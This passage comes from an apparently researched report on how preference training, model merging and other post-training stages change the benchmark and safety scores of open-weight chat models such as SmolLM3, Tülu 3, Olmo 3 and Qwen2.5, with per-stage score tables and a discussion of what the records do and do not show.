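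Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support the safety claim. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, and most scored slightly higher on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, although the differences are small enough to be sampling error. The point about availability is reasonable for people who want to misuse a model, since merging gives them little that is new. But it doesn't apply to ordinary users of a chat service, who would otherwise have had the instruct model.

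Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Kozodoi and colleagues did measure refusals, and their results suggest that dilution weakens them. They averaged five 4-billion-parameter specialists at the optimal training time. Only one specialist had learned safety, and the merged model refused 25.5% of harmful requests. A model merged with TIES, which dilutes each specialist's changes less, refused 53.5%. In the medical and financial merges, models made with SLERP gave safe replies to about 92% of hostile prompts from Anthropic's red-team data, while those made with MergeAlign, which adds the whole alignment vector, did so for about 98%. Thakkar and colleagues found that scaling the vectors down made the results worse. A developer who merges an aligned model with its own base cannot avoid dilution this way, because adding the whole alignment vector to the base gives back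 the aligned model.

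## What do the records of released open-weight models show?

Laboratories that release open-weight models often train on more data than most of the experiments above used, and they adjust each stage until the finished model does well on a wide range of tests. A few publish results from the intermediate stages. In these records, preference training raises most scores, and some of the losses seen afterwards come from other stages of training.

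### SmolLM3 and a loss with an earlier cause

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or reason at length first. After pretraining, the developers extended it to long documents, trained it on about 140 billion tokens of written-out reasoning, and ran SFT on about 8 billion tokens. For the preference stage, they used anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that they found more stable. Scores then improved in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following, chat and multilingual tasks, but had fallen on RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts.

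The developers traced the drop in RULER scores to the reasoning stage, and mention the length limit of the preference data only as an additional factor. That data went no further than 24,000 tokens, while RULER uses much longer texts. The developers don't give RULER scores for each stage or explain how they traced the loss, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Meta's experience suggests that short preference data is not enough to make a model lose its ability to handle long texts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that SFT on short texts alone severely damaged this ability, and that adding 0.1% of synthetic long-text data gave the best balance between performance on short and long texts. DPO on short texts did not harm it, provided that the SFT model already handled long texts well. Meta's researchers suspect that this is because DPO took fewer training steps than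 SFT.

Hugging Face used merging to restore SmolLM3's ability to handle long texts. It averaged the preference-trained checkpoints, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that still had this ability, weighting them 90% and 10%. The merged model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Choosing the earlier checkpoint mattered because the SFT model had already been through the reasoning stage and presumably had the same weakness. If the developers had blamed preference training, they might have merged with the SFT model instead. The successful repair does not prove their diagnosis, though, because merging in an early checkpoint dilutes the changes from every later stage.

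### Tülu 3 after each stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that are missing from SmolLM3's record. The Allen Institute for AI trained chat models from Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes. It used SFT, then DPO with a correction for answer length, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward only when a program confirms its answer.

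Each cell below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Bold marks a fall at the DPO stage. PopQA tests knowledge of facts about people and things, many of them obscure, and the safety score is an average of six tests. Test settings differ between model sizes, so scores can only be compared within a cell.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 |
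| PopQA | 29.3 / 29.3 / 29.1 | 48.6 / **46.3** / 46.5 | 55.7 / **55.4** / 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 55.7 / 67.9 / 67.6 | – |
| BBH | 69.7 / **68.7** / 69.0 | 82.6 / 84.8 / 85.0 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.6 |
| DROP | 61.3 / 62.5 / 62.6 | 77.2 / **74.1** / 74.3 | – |
| MATH | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 63.4 / **59.9** / 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 / 84.3 / 87.6 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 93.5 | 93.6 / 94.2 / 95.5 |
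| HumanEval | 86.2 / **83.9** / 83.9 | 92.9 / **92.4** / 92.4 | 95.7 / 97.2 / 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 / **78.6** / 79.2 | 87.3 / 88.4 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 93.9 / 92.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 / **87.2** / 85.5 | 94.4 / **89.0** / 88.3 | 87.7 / **85.5** / 86.7 |

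DPO raised Tülu 3's GSM8K scores at every model size, by 8.1 points on the smallest model, whereas Meng and colleagues saw scores fall in most of their runs. One likely reason is that Tülu 3's pool of preference prompts included about 35,000 on mathematics, while Meng and colleagues used only UltraFeedback.

However, including relevant prompts did not always prevent a score from falling. About 64,000 of the 425,000 prompts in the pool concerned safety or requests that a model should decline, yet safety was the only score that fell at all three model sizes, dropping by more than 5 points on the two smaller models.

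Most of the other falls are small. The 8B model's loss on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164. The largest model's 3.5-point loss on MATH is larger, but reinforcement learning then added 7.4 points. Comparing only the SFT model with the finished one would show a gain of 3.9 points but not the fall in between.

### A finished chat model trained further

The Tülu 3 report also contains a much clearer alignment tax. Nvidia took Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, and trained it further with a reward model to make Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B. Lambert and colleagues ran both models through the same tests:

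| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.4 | 66.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| PopQA | 46.4 | 36.4 |
| DROP | 77.0 | 68.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| MATH | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| IFEval | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| Safety | 76.5 | 69.0 |

The win rate nearly doubled, but ten of the other eleven scores fell. Some of the loss may come from formatting. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison come from models that did not follow the format of the worked examples or that made repetitive errors. MMLU, which they tested without worked examples, fell by only 1.5 points, which would fit this explanation.

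It may also have mattered that Nvidia started from another company's finished model. GSM8K scores also fell under every method when Meng and colleagues trained finished chat models. The Tülu 3 team controlled every stage and could adjust SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to suit one another, which Nvidia could not do. But the two projects also used different data and algorithms, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

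### Olmo 3 after each stage

The same institute later published a fuller record in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. For most of the preference pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B. Hugging Face had made SmolLM3's reasoning pairs in the same way.

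The cells again give scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with drops at the DPO stage in bold. The last figure for the 32B Think model comes from version 3.1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. AIME is a mathematics competition, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench test programming, and IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder.

| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
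|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 / **74.8** / 77.8 | 85.3 / **85.2** / 86.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 |
| PopQA | 20.8 / 24.7 / 23.7 | 33.1 / 37.0 / 30.9 | 16.5 / 20.7 / 14.1 | 23.7 / 28.5 / 25.0 |
| GPQA | 45.8 / 48.6 / 46.2 | 55.7 / 57.6 / 56.7 | 30.0 / 37.9 / 40.4 | 41.3 / 47.9 / 48.6 |
| BBH | 84.1 / **83.7** / 86.6 | 88.8 / 89.1 / 88.6 | 51.0 / 69.3 / 71.2 | 69.0 / 82.1 / 84.0 |
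| MATH | 94.4 / **92.4** / 95.1 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 78.1 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 |
| MBPP+ | 63.2 / **63.0** / 64.7 | 66.7 / 67.2 / 68.3 | 56.5 / **55.9** / 60.2 | 61.5 / 63.6 / 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.3 | 20.0 / **18.8** / 29.5 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 |
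| IFEval | 77.9 / **75.9** / 88.2 | 83.9 / **80.6** / 93.8 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 87.7 / **87.3** / 88.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 / **28.3** / 41.6 | 37.0 / **34.4** / 68.1 | 27.4 / 29.3 / 32.3 | 29.7 / 36.3 / 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 69.1 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 / 67.7 / 70.7 | 64.8 / 65.3 / 83.6 | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 | 92.1 / **88.9** / 89.5 |

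Across the full report's 74 comparisons of this kind, DPO raised 61 scores and lowered 13. Seven of the 13 drops were larger than one point.

Ettinger and colleagues also measured how much scores vary when the same model is retested. The standard deviation was 0.25 points on MATH, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.48 on GPQA. The 7B Think model's two-point loss on MATH is therefore well outside this variation, but the 32B Think model's 1.9-point gain on GPQA is not. The losses in instruction following are harder to judge because another table in the report gives the 32B Think model's IFEval scores as 83.7 and 82.3, a fall of 1.4 points rather than 3.3. Still, both Think models got worse on both instruction-following tests.

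The developers trained two copies of an earlier 7B Think checkpoint, one with DPO and the other with SFT on the chosen answers alone. SFT lowered all ten reported scores, and the average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised the average to 72.9 and lowered only MMLU, BBH and IFEval. IFEval fell by about the same amount in both copies, from 79.7 to 76.0 with SFT and 75.2 with DPO, so the chosen answers may have harmed instruction following under either loss. On the other nine tests, DPO did much better than SFT with the same chosen answers, even though other models had written every answer in the pairs.

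The Instruct models' large gains also call for some caution. The developers began Instruct training from the Think SFT model, which scored 94.4 on MATH at 7B. The score fell to 65.1 after SFT on direct answers, then rose to 79.6 after DPO. DPO may have produced part of that gain by restoring an ability the model already had. Ettinger and colleagues also note that MATH and AIME scores rise with answer length, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

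### Losses that belong to another stage

On PopQA, DPO raised the scores of all four Olmo models by about four to five points, and reinforcement learning then lowered all four. The final 7B Instruct model scored 2.4 points below its SFT checkpoint, although DPO had raised its score by 4.2 points. Someone comparing only the SFT and final checkpoints might wrongly conclude that preference training had erased facts.

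Because the institute released the checkpoints, outsiders can test each stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures how well Olmo 3 checkpoints distinguish coherent from incoherent descriptions of a study's methods when they judge a source. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The paper describes this as a steady improvement, although the score fell after DPO. The models could barely detect fabricated statistics at any stage, with scores between 0.02 and 0.06. This weakness was already there after SFT, so preference training did not introduce it.

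Developers also sometimes accept losses deliberately. Preference data tends to favour long answers, so the Olmo developers removed chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on AIME and MATH, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they read them, and the model with shorter answers performed better after reinforcement learning. A lower score at the preference stage is therefore not always a reason to reject a checkpoint.

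### Choosing data until the scores hold

The recipes in these records were selected after developers tried alternatives. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and picked checkpoints partly by their test scores. Lambert and colleagues used the tests in the table above to help choose their preference data, although they kept a second set of tests unseen until development was over. The records show that a well-equipped team can usually avoid capability losses, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when someone runs DPO once on a public dataset.

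The developers' own trials show how much the choice of data matters. In this experiment on a 7B Instruct checkpoint, they compared several sets of preference pairs:

| Preference data | BBH | MATH | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.7 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Pairs from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| New pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
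| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 53.6 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Large model against small model | 49.5 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| The last two combined | 66.9 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The old pairs lowered the coding score by 5.2 points and slightly improved instruction following. The pairs from a large and a small model raised the coding score by 4.1 points but lowered the IFEval instruction-following score by 4.6. Combining the last two sets left IFEval almost unchanged and raised the other four scores. Testing only one of these datasets could have led to the wrong conclusion about which abilities DPO damages.

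Ettinger and colleagues think the first set of new pairs did poorly because strong models had written nearly all the answers, so the chosen and rejected answers differed too little in quality. They made the rejected answers worse, which brought the coding score back above its starting value.

Adding more data on a subject does not reliably preserve a model's ability in it. When the developers increased the share of coding prompts, coding scores fell. The best amount of data also varied by test, so any single stopping point is a compromise between abilities. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and could fall after that, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising when the others began to drop.

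### How developers use merging

Merging is common in these pipelines, but often for a different purpose than in the work of Lin and colleagues. Meta averaged models at the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages of Llama 3. The Olmo developers merged two versions trained at different learning rates to make the SFT checkpoint for their Think models, then ran DPO on it. Both teams combined versions from the same stage, which can smooth out differences between training runs but doesn't restore an earlier model's abilities.

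Of these merges, only SmolLM3's final blend includes a checkpoint from before alignment. It is also a favourable case, because the developers knew which ability the model had lost and had a checkpoint that still had it. Hugging Face reports that the blend kept its performance on a wide range of other tasks, but does not publish scores from just before and just after the merge. The record therefore supports merging as a way to restore long-text ability, but does not show how much the merge weakened instruction following, where Hu and colleagues saw some of their largest losses.

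### Base and instruct releases of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

Most companies release only a base model and a finished instruct model. Harmon and colleagues compared such pairs question by question. The table shows the correct answers each instruct model lost and gained relative to its base, as a percentage of all questions and corrected for guessing. The last two rows show reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from the same Qwen and Llama base models.

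| Model | Lost, all | Gained, all | Lost, culture | Lost, knowledge | Lost, maths | Gained, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
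| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 22.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 35.0 |

Harmon and colleagues describe the forgetting from instruction tuning as low to moderate, with spikes in culture and knowledge and substantial gains in mathematics. They also find less forgetting in larger models. Total forgetting fell from 8.5% to 6.7% across the four Qwen sizes, but culture losses were higher at 32B than at 3B, and knowledge losses more than doubled.

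The category names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two BBH tasks, one on whether a statement about sport is plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two MMLU subjects with a reading test and an object-counting task. The liberal-arts category, which covers history, law, geography and similar MMLU subjects, is a better guide to factual knowledge. In that category, the 32B Qwen model lost 5.3% and gained 4.6%, and Llama lost 7.6% and gained 9.8%. These figures do not suggest a broad loss of facts.

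The gains in mathematics are also uncertain. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics questions, the base models answered without writing out any reasoning, while the instruct models reasoned step by step. Some of the improvement could come from this difference.

Even with identical prompts, a comparison with the base model could not separate the effects of preference optimisation from those of SFT and any reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek models, trained by SFT alone on reasoning written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model, lost about as many answers overall as the instruct models, and slightly more in culture. A model can therefore show this pattern of forgetting without preference optimisation.
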